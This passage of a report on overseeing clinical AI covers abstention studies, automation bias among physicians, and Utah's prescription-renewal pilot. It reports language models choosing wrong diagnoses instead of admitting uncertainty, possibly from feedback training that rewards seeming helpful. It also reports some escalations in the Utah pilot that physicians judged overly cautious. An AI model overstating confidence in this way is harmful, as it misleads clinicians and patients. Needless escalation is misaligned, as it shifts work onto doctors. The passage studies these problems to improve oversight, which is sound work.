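*Conformal prediction* returns a set of possible answers instead of one. The developer chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, such as 90% of the time. If the set has only one answer, the system can go ahead. If it has several, the system can request a test that would distinguish them or hand the case to a doctor.

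Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, use two versions of the method, and the simpler one works as follows. Let $f(x)_y$ be the probability that the model assigns to answer $y$ for patient $x$. The developer takes old cases with known answers and gives each one the score $1 - f(x)_y$, where $y$ is the correct answer. A high score means that the model thought the correct answer was unlikely. The developer then finds the cutoff $\hat{q}$ that about 90% of the scores don't exceed. For a new patient, the set contains every answer whose score is within the cutoff:

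$$C(x) = \{y : 1 - f(x)_y \le \hat{q}\}$$

The guarantee is

$$P(y \in C(x)) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $y$ is now the new patient's true answer and $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate, here 0.1.

For example, suppose there are 99 old cases and the 90th-lowest score is 0.75, so the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 25%. If the model gives a breathless patient a 55% chance of pneumonia, 30% of heart failure, 10% of a clot in the lung and 5% of asthma, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure.

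The guarantee holds because the new patient is one more case of the same kind. If someone ranked all 100 scores, the new patient's score would be equally likely to land in any position, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The model doesn't need to be calibrated, or even good, though a poor model produces larger sets.

Conformal prediction requires the old and new cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. This assumption fails when the patient population changes. If the clinic takes over a nursing home, many of its new patients will have several illnesses at once, and the model may give their correct diagnoses lower probabilities. The old cutoff will then exclude more of those diagnoses. The sets of possible diagnoses might contain the right answer only 70% of the time, while the software still reports 90%. The developer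 can recalculate the cutoff from recent patients, but only after learning their correct diagnoses.

The guarantee is also an average across patients, so it could fail for people with kidney disease. And it doesn't ensure that the sets are useful. When Machcha and colleagues had GPT-4o reason step by step on one group of questions, its sets contained 5.71 answers on average, which seems to be every option. Without step-by-step reasoning, the average was 3.0, although the model's accuracy was about 67% either way. The difference may come partly from OpenAI's interface, which returns only some of the model's probabilities.

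### Questions with a missing fact

Machcha and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether language models abstain when they should. They took about 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams, and AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical reasoning questions. They prepared four versions of each question: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one without its most informative fact, and one with both changes. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, chose the fact to remove.

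Most models rarely abstained, even when the fact was missing. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, abstained on 1.4% of the complete AMBOSS questions and 3.9% of the incomplete ones, while its accuracy fell from 55% to 44%. The OpenAI models' abstention rate on AMBOSS appears as zero throughout, even for questions with no option to abstain, so the zeros may be missing data.

Some models abstained often but not very selectively. When Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, reasoned step by step, it abstained on 56% of the complete AMBOSS questions and 66% of the incomplete ones. It was right on about 57% of the complete questions it answered, compared with 46% when it had to answer all of them, so abstaining removed some errors but left many.

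Machcha and colleagues also compared the models' abstentions with human judgement. Annotators thought that abstaining was appropriate for 38 of 49 incomplete questions. The models in this check, all from the Qwen family, abstained on only 5 of those 38 (13%) and on 2 of the 11 that the annotators considered answerable (18%). Machcha and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rarely abstain unnecessarily, since 5 of their 7 abstentions (71%) were correct. But abstaining at random would have been correct 78% of the time, because 38 of the 49 questions called for it. The sample is tiny, but it provides no evidence that the models could tell the two groups apart.

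The paper measures uncertainty by the size of the conformal sets and concludes that offering an option to abstain makes models more uncertain than removing a key fact does. For Phi-4, the average set grew from 3.3 answers to 4.2 with the abstention option and to 3.9 with the fact removed. This is less convincing than it sounds, because the abstention option is itself an extra answer that can enter the set. The average could therefore rise by almost one even if the model were just as sure about the medical question.

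Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little consistent difference to abstention. This fits with Zheng and colleagues' finding that stated confidence added no consistent benefit to their escalation controller.

### When the wording changes the answer

Whether a model abstains can also depend on how the option to abstain is worded. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on questions from Indian and American medical exams and on difficult real cases published by the *JAMA* journals. They replaced the correct answer to each question with one of three options ("None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance"), so choosing that option was the only way to avoid a wrong answer.

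On the *JAMA* cases, with only three wrong answers left, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" just over 50% of the time. It chose "I don't know" 25% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing among four options, and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. Most of the other models also chose "None of the Above" most often and "I need assistance" least often.

Choosing a wrong diagnosis over "I don't know" is hard to justify, though there is a partial defence. If the model has identified the diagnosis and found that it isn't listed, "None of the Above" is true and "I don't know" is arguably false. The practical lesson for a hospital is to test the exact wording that the product uses, and to test again if the developer changes it.

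Guo and colleagues then offered "None of the Above" and "I don't know" together. They told the models to choose "None of the Above" if they could rule out every answer and "I don't know" if they weren't certain enough to make a diagnosis. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time. On the *JAMA* cases, the 17 models chose it 5% of the time on average and chose a wrong answer 71% of the time. GPT-5.2's share of wrong answers on these cases rose by three percentage points after "I don't know" was added, but it answered only 400 of them, so the increase could be due to chance.

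Guo and colleagues call the gap between a model's accuracy and its abstention rate the "humility deficit", and report that it generally grows with model size. Higher accuracy increases the deficit unless the abstention rate rises as much. A model that guesses at random among four options scores 25% on both tests and has no deficit. GPT-5.2 had a clear deficit, but it chose "None of the Above" more often than the older GPT-4o, which did so about 30% of the time. The abstention test also contained no questions with a correct answer, so a model that always abstained would have scored perfectly. The test shows that models abstain too little when every answer is wrong, but it doesn't measure how often they would abstain unnecessarily.

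The paper attributes the problem to training on human feedback, which can reward models for agreeing with users and appearing helpful. That is plausible, but the study didn't compare models trained with and without that feedback.

### Physicians and models on the same task

Models' low abstention rates would matter less if physicians also rarely abstained. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians with models on grading answers, not on treating patients. Five language models answered 3,800 German medical questions. Ten physicians and nine language models then marked the answers correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge.

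The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of answers overall, and two of the strongest, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained. The two models that abstained most, at 6.4% and 4.2%, did so at similar rates on easy and hard questions. They also agreed least with the physicians' consensus, so their abstentions are little evidence of good judgement.

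Part of this contrast comes from the study's design. The physicians rated how hard each question was, and someone who can't judge an answer will probably call the question hard. The physicians also varied widely, with the middle half abstaining on between 7% and 41% of the hardest questions. The models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so the results may not reflect what they can do with more computation.

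Gemini 3 Flash also did about as well as the physicians without ever abstaining. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians graded, it matched their consensus on 87.8% of answers, while the average physician matched the consensus of the others on 88.3%, excluding answers on which they abstained. However, a hospital that relied on this model would get no indication of which grades to check to find the 12% that differed from the consensus.

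None of these three studies tested the leading models of late 2026, and newer models may abstain more sensibly. But the larger and more accurate models in these studies weren't reliably better at abstaining, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a model with a higher exam score will abstain better.

### Looking for the missing evidence

A low confidence score doesn't indicate what to do next. *KnowGuard* (Dang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to have the model identify the specific evidence it is missing instead of estimating its confidence. In the paper's tests, GPT-4 plays a doctor who at first knows only a patient's age, sex and main complaint. A second program plays the patient and holds the rest of the record. In each round, the doctor model either gives an answer or abstains by asking another question.

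KnowGuard helps with this choice by searching a *knowledge graph*, a database of linked medical facts such as "this drug can cause that disease". Dang and colleagues built theirs from more than 300 World Health Organization guidelines. After each reply from the patient, the software retrieves facts related to the reply and to facts it has already found. It ranks them by how relevant they are, how well they connect to earlier findings and whether they concern similar patients, then gives the best ones to GPT-4. In one example, a patient has abdominal pain, and the search finds a link between acute pancreatitis and a class of HIV drugs, which leads the system to the right diagnosis.

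Dang and colleagues tested this on 3,061 cases from three collections. They compared it with several other methods, including one that simply asked the model whether to answer or continue and one that had it rate its confidence from 1 to 5. All three methods below also had the model explain its reasoning and combined several of its attempts:

| Method | Accuracy | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
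| Confidence rating from 1 to 5 | 58–64% | 2.6–5.0 |
| Answer or continue | 65–73% | 12.2–13.8 |
| KnowGuard | 72–74% | 5.3–6.5 |

On average, KnowGuard was 3.9 percentage points more accurate than the answer-or-continue method and used 7.3 fewer rounds of questions. The accuracy gain was 8.7 points on one collection but only 1.2 and 2.0 on the others. The reduction in questions, which patients would probably appreciate, is therefore the more consistent result.

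The simulated patient made the task easier than a real consultation, because it answered truthfully from a complete record. Real patients forget things, and the test that would settle the matter may not have been ordered. Abstaining always meant asking another question, so the study doesn't show whether the system would hand over a case that no further question could resolve. KnowGuard gives GPT-4 better evidence, but GPT-4 still makes the final decision to stop.

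### The case for an explicit "I don't know"

Andrea Sikora, Leo Celi and Raja-Elie Abdulnour argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in May 2026 that clinical AI should be built to abstain when it is unsure. According to CancerConnect's *When AI Can’t Say “I Don’t Know”*, their argument starts from what hospitals expect of a new doctor. A trainee who is unsure about a laboratory result should say so and ask for help, which gives the team time to look again. Many AI tools answer even when the information is incomplete or contradictory. Sikora and colleagues propose that these tools should flag such problems, recognise questions outside their area, offer several explanations when no single one is clearly right, and ask for human review when confidence is low. Health systems could then compare how often a tool expresses uncertainty with how often it is right.

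Celi is also senior author of a framework for "humble" AI published in *BMJ Health and Care Informatics* in March 2026. According to MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI*, one module scores how certain the model should be, given how complex the case is. If the model's confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, the system pauses and asks for particular tests or more history, or recommends a specialist. *Beyond overconfidence*, an article on the same framework, applies the idea to clinicians too and says they should look for evidence against their first impression.

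In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), Maximin Lange, a co-author of the framework, says that in early tests it raised the rate at which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question from under 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%. These results show that a model's tendency to ask questions is easy to change, but not that the model can tell when a question is needed, because a model that always asked would also score well. Lange acknowledges that the tests used only written cases.

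The same article describes a study that suggests why ordinary exams miss this problem. Marc Succi and colleagues at Mass General Brigham tested 21 language models on 29 written cases. The models were usually good at naming the final diagnosis but much worse at keeping a broad list of possibilities while facts were still coming in. An exam that scores only the final answer would not reveal this weakness, and it may even encourage guessing, because a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero.

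There is also an ethical argument that doesn't depend on the model being right about its own limits. Bioethics Today's *Computer Says* argues that a system can prompt clinicians to use their own judgement, for example by telling them that a patient's data are too incomplete to justify a decision. Reading "no kidney test since March" gives a doctor a reason to stop and think that a confident draft doesn't.

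### Whether abstention only moves the work

A model that is allowed to stop can avoid every error by never answering. One that stops less often may still return the difficult work to the people it was supposed to help. With the 99% threshold in the renewal example, the assistant passes 600 requests a week to the doctor. At two minutes each, that is 20 hours of work, and these are probably the requests that take longest.

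This objection is good against a high threshold but weaker against abstention in general. Without the assistant, the doctor would spend about 33 hours on all 1,000 requests. With the 80% threshold, the doctor reviews only 100, which take a little over 8 hours even at five minutes each. The time saving disappears if the doctor also has to check the other 900 carefully, so it depends on how far the hospital trusts the assistant's confident decisions.

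The objection is strongest against a model that abstains on the wrong cases. If the assistant abstained on 100 requests chosen at random, about 4 of them would be ones it would otherwise get wrong, compared with 22 in the table. The doctor would do the same amount of work but prevent far fewer errors. This is why the 97% question rate is hard to judge by itself, and why Qwen2.5-7B's high abstention rate is unimpressive.

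The handover also needs to be useful to the person who receives it. In *Can AI Say “I Don’t Know” in Clinical Medicine?*, a response to the *New England Journal* article, Monnerat says that hospitals should define who reviews flagged outputs and how fast. If the assistant reports only low confidence, the doctor has to read the whole record to find out why, but if it reports that the kidney test is missing, a receptionist can arrange one. A blocking condition can already catch that missing test, so it makes sense to use fixed rules for the facts that a decision always needs and confidence for the rest.

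A hospital can test a model's abstention before relying on it. It could take 200 old renewal requests that were safe to approve, delete an essential fact from 100 of them, and count the abstentions in each group. If the model abstains on 90 of the incomplete requests and 5 of the complete ones, its abstentions are worth having a doctor review. If it abstains on 60 of the incomplete requests and 55 of the complete ones, the doctor would do almost as well reviewing requests picked at random.

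## Do clinicians catch the errors they are asked to review?

Even if the assistant hands over the right requests, the reviewing doctor still has to notice what is wrong. Researchers have tested how often doctors do this by deliberately giving them wrong AI advice. Most results are discouraging, though they vary with the task and how the review works.

### What a review point has to specify

An instruction that "a doctor checks the renewals" leaves most of the design open. A hospital that wants a useful review point has at least six decisions to make:

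| Decision | Weak choice | Stronger choice |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Whichever doctor is free | A named doctor who knows the drugs, with a named deputy |
| What they see | The finished draft | The draft, the latest kidney result with its date, and the patient's message |
| In what order | Draft first | Record first, then the draft |
| How long they have | Whatever is left at the end of clinic | Five minutes per request, with no other duties |
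| What they may change | Sign or reject | Sign, edit, reject, order a test or phone the patient |
| What happens if they do nothing | The renewal goes out after 24 hours | The renewal waits, and the deputy gets it before the tablets run out |

When a doctor is off sick, automatically approving the requests in their queue means nobody reviews them, but automatically refusing them leaves patients without their medicine. The deadline for each request should therefore depend on how many tablets the patient has left, and the request has to go to someone else if the doctor hasn't responded by then.

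A doctor who can only sign or reject has no good option for a prescription renewal that is probably fine but needs a blood test. Rejecting it makes the patient start the request again, so some doctors will sign anyway. The information on the screen also limits what a reviewer can catch. A doctor who sees only the draft can check the dose against the usual range, but would need to be able to open a scanned letter to discover that the assistant missed it.

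### When the review takes place

Review before release is the only kind that can keep an error from reaching the patient. But reviewing all 1,000 requests takes about 33 hours a week, and patients wait while the doctor works through the queue.

Reviewing a sample afterwards takes less time. A doctor who reads a random 10% of the week's renewals needs a little over three hours. But each unsafe renewal has only a 10% chance of being in the sample, and by then the patient may already be taking the tablets. Sampling is mainly useful for estimating how often the assistant makes errors, and this takes longer when errors are rare. If a software update causes one dangerous renewal a week, the sample will take ten weeks on average to include one.

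A hospital can also ask the doctor to read the record and decide whether to renew before the software shows its draft. The draft can't influence that first decision, and if it differs, the doctor has a reason to look again. This takes at least as long as working without the software, so it makes sense only for a small share of requests or for very risky drugs.

Independent decisions are also the best way to measure how accurate the assistant is. If doctors see the draft first, their agreement may come partly from the draft's influence, as probably happened in Normand and colleagues' study of medication reviews.

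### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

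For AI in medical devices that need outside certification, these duties apply from 2 August 2028, under the postponement described earlier. Article 14 does not require a doctor to approve every output. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a hospital could argue that reviewing a sample is enough for low-risk renewals. The article also sets no minimum time per case or minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A provider could satisfy much of it with a good screen, a stop button and a training course, and still not know whether reviewers notice mistakes.

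### Physicians who receive wrong advice

A randomised trial in Pakistan suggests that training alone isn't enough to prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In sessions between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

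Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the most likely diagnosis was also lower with flawed advice, at 76.1% compared with 90.5%.

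These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted drop on the flawed cases was about 28 points. However, the trial had no group without AI. The comparison group had correct advice on every case, which probably raised its scores, so some of the difference may have arisen because the other group lacked that help, not because it was misled.

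*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health-care professionals that included a baseline without AI advice. Wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without it. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), so the same willingness to follow the AI helped them when it was right.

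The largest effect comes from an experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. The share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly depended on the suggestion:

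| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were simulated and no patient's care depended on their readings, so these rates shouldn't be applied directly to a clinic.

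However, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which physicians' accuracy held steady even when a language model gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. With explanations, laypeople were about 13% more accurate when the model was right and about 21% less accurate when it was wrong. The article attributes the physicians' steady accuracy to their expertise.

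Expertise can't be the full explanation, since the experienced radiologists had plenty of it. Another likely factor is how easily the physician can check the answer. *Cognitive reshaping* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. The category of an ambiguous mammogram is hard to verify because it is a matter of degree and nothing else in the image settles it. But a physician who knows that a diagnosis is incompatible with the patient's symptoms can reject it, however persuasive the model's explanation is.

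Doctors reviewing the renewal assistant's drafts should be good at spotting an outdated kidney test, because the date is on the screen, but ordinary software can spot that too. Once blocking conditions catch the errors that are easy to check, doctors are left with questions such as whether a standard dose suits a frail patient. Reviewers are most likely to accept the draft's errors on questions like these.

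Reviewing a draft may be harder than judging a diagnosis, because the doctor has to find a reason to change finished text. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025), 20 primary-care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to simulated patient messages. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. The physicians missed about two-thirds of them and sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

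Clinicians seem to edit more in live use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the AI's drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. But the drafts were longer than clinicians' own replies, so many of the edits may have been cuts. Frequent editing therefore doesn't show that clinicians catch errors, because a doctor can shorten a message and improve its tone without noticing that it names the wrong drug.

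### Why rare errors are harder to catch

The suggestions in these experiments were wrong in half of the cases in the Pakistani trial and in 30% of the later mammograms. A clinical product with such error rates would probably not stay in use for long, so reviewers in practice look for much rarer errors, which people are worse at catching.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects in images that resembled baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did, although the tools were no harder to see. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before they report something.

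This can happen even when reviewers respond sensibly to what they see. Suppose something looks slightly wrong to the doctor in 90% of unsafe renewal requests and 10% of safe ones. Among all 1,000 requests, the doctor would suspect 18 unsafe ones and 98 safe ones. If the doctor investigates them all, more than five out of six will turn out to be safe. After a few weeks, most doctors would probably wait for a stronger suspicion before opening the full record, and would then miss some of the 18 unsafe requests.

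The doctor also gets little feedback. If the doctor approves an unsafe renewal, the error usually goes unnoticed and the doctor may never hear about it, while a false alarm immediately takes up five minutes. Both encourage the doctor to sign more quickly.

### Whether a better-designed review solves the problem

One could reply that hospitals shouldn't ask anyone to look for 20 unsafe requests among 1,000. If reviewers see only the 67 requests stopped by the kidney trigger described earlier, 18 of those (27%) are unsafe. Under the same assumption about suspicions, about 16 of the unsafe requests and 5 of the safe ones would look wrong to the doctor. More than three in four suspicions would then be justified, so each is worth investigating.

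Suppose the reviewers catch 15 of the 18. Patients still receive five unsafe renewals a week, because the reviewers miss three and the trigger never stopped the other two. At five minutes each, the 67 reviews take about five and a half hours. A doctor who read all 1,000 requests would need 33 hours and would have to find 15 of the 20 unsafe ones to do as well, so selecting the cases is a large improvement.

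The assumption that reviewers catch 15 of the 18 unsafe renewals is weak. If they caught only a third, as in the study by Biro and colleagues, they would miss 12, and 14 unsafe renewals would go out in total. Making errors common doesn't ensure that people catch them. The radiologists followed wrong suggestions even though these appeared in nearly a third of the cases.

A third is probably too pessimistic for stopped requests. The physicians in these experiments saw a confident wrong answer with no warning, whereas a stopped request comes with one. If the screen shows "kidney function has fallen since the last prescription" and no draft, the doctor has a specific problem to solve and no finished answer to accept. Showing the same request with a completed draft and a small yellow flag would lose much of this advantage.

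The hospital can measure the catch rate. Staff could add a few invented unsafe requests to the queue each week, and software would withdraw them before they reach a pharmacy. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If reviewers miss half of the test requests, the hospital knows the review is weak before a patient is hurt. The test requests also make unsafe cases less rare and give reviewers feedback they would otherwise lack. But they take time, and reviewers who learn to recognise them may look less carefully at everything else.

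Another option is to add a second reviewer. If each reviewer misses one unsafe request in six and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 36, or one every two weeks at 18 unsafe requests a week. In practice, their mistakes will often coincide because both read the same record and may trust the same misleading summary. A second reviewer helps most if neither reviewer sees the other's decision.

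None of this helps with the two unsafe requests that the trigger missed, because no reviewer sees them. A 10% sample of the 933 unflagged requests has a 19% chance of including at least one of the two. The best way to reduce the number of missed requests is to improve the trigger.

### Physician sign-off in Google's g-AMIE study

Google researchers designed a more careful review process than most hospitals could provide. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested g-AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text but leaves diagnosis and treatment advice to a physician. One part of the system asks the questions, and another checks each reply before the patient sees it, making up to three attempts to remove any individual medical advice. After the interview, the system writes a clinical note with possible diagnoses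 and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

A physician then reviews the case on a screen that the researchers designed with help from ten doctors. It shows the full conversation, the note and the draft message side by side. The physician can edit the note and message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Nothing goes to the patient until the physician decides, which they can do at any convenient time.

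Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario took place three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary-care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians were not allowed to give advice. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the results without knowing who had done the interview, and independent physicians judged the outcome.

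According to an automated rater, g-AMIE listed the correct diagnosis first in 81.7% of cases, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career physicians. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

Physicians approved the patient message, sometimes after edits, in 56 of the 60 cases. g-AMIE's top diagnosis was wrong in 11 cases, so at least seven approved messages would have given the simulated patient the wrong leading diagnosis unless an edit corrected it. Edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 cases and made it worse in 13.

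The independent physicians judged the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE cases, though this was still a higher proportion than in either comparison group. The proportion was low mostly because the reviewer had not edited the notes well. Edits helped more when the original work was weaker, and they improved the diagnoses in 12 of the early-career physicians' cases.

This fits the argument by Emanuel and his co-authors that as AI improves, a reviewer adds less and can do harm. But 13 cases against 4 is a small sample, and the study measured diagnostic quality, not harm, so it doesn't show whether the reviewers stopped enough dangerous treatments to justify the review. Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised trial in which access to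 GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself.

Some errors were also hard for reviewers to see. The examiners had listed ten warning signs that each interview should cover, and g-AMIE asked about 64.2% of them on average, more than either comparison group. To catch the omissions, a reviewer had to notice which questions were missing from a long conversation. Very few reviewers acted on them, and they asked for a follow-up consultation in only four cases.

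Real reviewers might do better than those in the study because they would know their patients and have more experience with the system. Vedadi and colleagues say that the study probably underestimates clinicians. But real reviewers might also do worse, because those in the study had no patients waiting and knew that experts would judge their decisions.

### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Utah is running a real version of the renewal example. Since January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. It confirms the patient's identity, asks about side effects and changes in health, and then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

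The plan was to reduce human review in steps. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians would review the first 250 patients in real time, the next 1,000 afterwards, and finally only a random sample.

In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made. It argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions. The state refused the next day. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), said the pilot was already operating safely because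 a licensed physician reviewed every renewal.

That defence depends on the physicians' ability to catch errors. It also stops applying in the pilot's second phase, when renewals go to the pharmacy first and a physician reviews them soon afterwards.

The pilot had not reached that phase by October 2026. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that a physician still had to approve every renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the threshold has risen from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 for each group of medicines, and that the office must still approve the move to the next phase. The office also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list of drugs. The pilot's first term ran until October 2026, and the pilot can continue only if the office grants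 an extension.

The new threshold is a clear improvement. Utah's pilots cover between about 20 and 200 drugs each, so 250 prescriptions in total could have included very few for the less common drugs. But even if none of the 250 cases in one group turns out to be unsafe, the true rate of unsafe cases could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the rule of three described earlier.

After five months, the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the remaining 9%. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and thought the other 31% were too cautious. The state said it welcomed this caution in a new system.

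At these rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommended renewals, and physicians would want more information about roughly 65 of them. Without review before release, all 65 would go to a pharmacy. These disagreements may be less serious than their number suggests. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months into the pilot, says Doctronic itself rated the reported disagreements from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". The state had heard of no serious safety incidents. It had received an outside report of vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

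The agreement rate doesn't measure how many errors the physicians missed. According to TechTarget, they judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily overlook a problem the AI hadn't asked about. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists better use of records among the pilot's improvements.

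According to the same slides, physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This would be good evidence if several physicians had judged the same requests without seeing the AI's recommendation. If they saw it first, some of their agreement with the AI could be due to automation bias. The slides don't include the figures or the method.

A high agreement rate can also hide the failures that matter most, just as an assistant that approves every request can be 98% accurate. Utah's rules partly address this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report agreement separately for the requests its AI accepts and those it denies. For newer pilots in which AI chooses a treatment, the state requires at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops. Doctronic's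 91% agreement on recommended renewals would fall short of the 95% requirement if the state measured it the same way.

The reviewers' independence matters too, because a company whose progress depends on reviewers agreeing with its AI has a reason to prefer reviewers who tend to agree. Each company in the programme employs the physician whose name appears on its prescriptions. The state says it verifies the key figures itself, and it has started an independent evaluation of Doctronic. In a newer pilot by Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes creams and gels for acne, a physician chosen by the medical board oversees the reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

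Nolla's pilot also shows how far review can shrink. Physicians check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before release. They review prescriptions for the next 400 patients weekly, after the AI has sent them. After that, they review at least 10% of prescriptions each month. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that August AI, which will renew prescriptions for stable adults, also moves from review before release to review afterwards. Both schedules may be reasonable for low-risk drugs. The most likely side effects of Nolla's products are redness, dryness and peeling, so a missed error usually does little harm.

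In the later phases, each prescription still carries the name of a licensed physician who may never have read it. This gives the patient someone to hold responsible, and the state says that patients keep all their usual legal remedies. But naming a physician doesn't make anyone more likely to notice an error. Under a 10% monthly sample, nine out of ten wrong prescriptions never reach a reviewer unless something else draws attention to them. The state's rules for these treatment pilots require full review of any reported harm, and a severe incident returns the whole system to physician approval. Both safeguards depend on a patient, a pharmacist or another doctor noticing and reporting the problem.

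## Do corrections reach the patient, the record and the model?

Like Utah's pilot, the renewal assistant will let some bad prescriptions through, including the two unsafe requests a week that the kidney trigger misses and no doctor reviews. When someone discovers one, the hospital has to protect the patient, find everyone else with the same problem, correct the record and get the developer to repair the software. Regulators have written detailed guidance on changing a model, but much less on patients who have already received its output.

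### Finding the first error

Suppose the hospital picks 50 of the week's 933 unstopped requests at random and a doctor checks them. The chance that the sample misses both unsafe requests is

$$\frac{883}{933}\times\frac{882}{932} \approx 0.896$$

The audit therefore finds at least one unsafe renewal in about 10% of weeks, and takes about ten weeks on average to find the first. There is a one in three chance that it finds none in the first ten weeks. After ten weeks, 20 unsafe renewals have gone out, and the hospital probably knows about one of them at most. If the doctor recognises only half of the unsafe renewals in the sample, the average wait rises to about 19 weeks.

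The doctor could instead look where errors are more likely. Suppose 100 of the 933 requests are for patients over 75 who take a drug that the kidneys clear, and both unsafe requests are among them. Checking 50 of those 100 would find at least one in about 75% of weeks. But if both unsafe requests come from other patients, this audit will never find them. Checking 40 requests from the high-risk group and 10 from the rest is a reasonable compromise. The doctor would then find an error in 64% of weeks if both unsafe requests are in the high-risk group, and would need about 42 weeks on average to find the first one if neither is.

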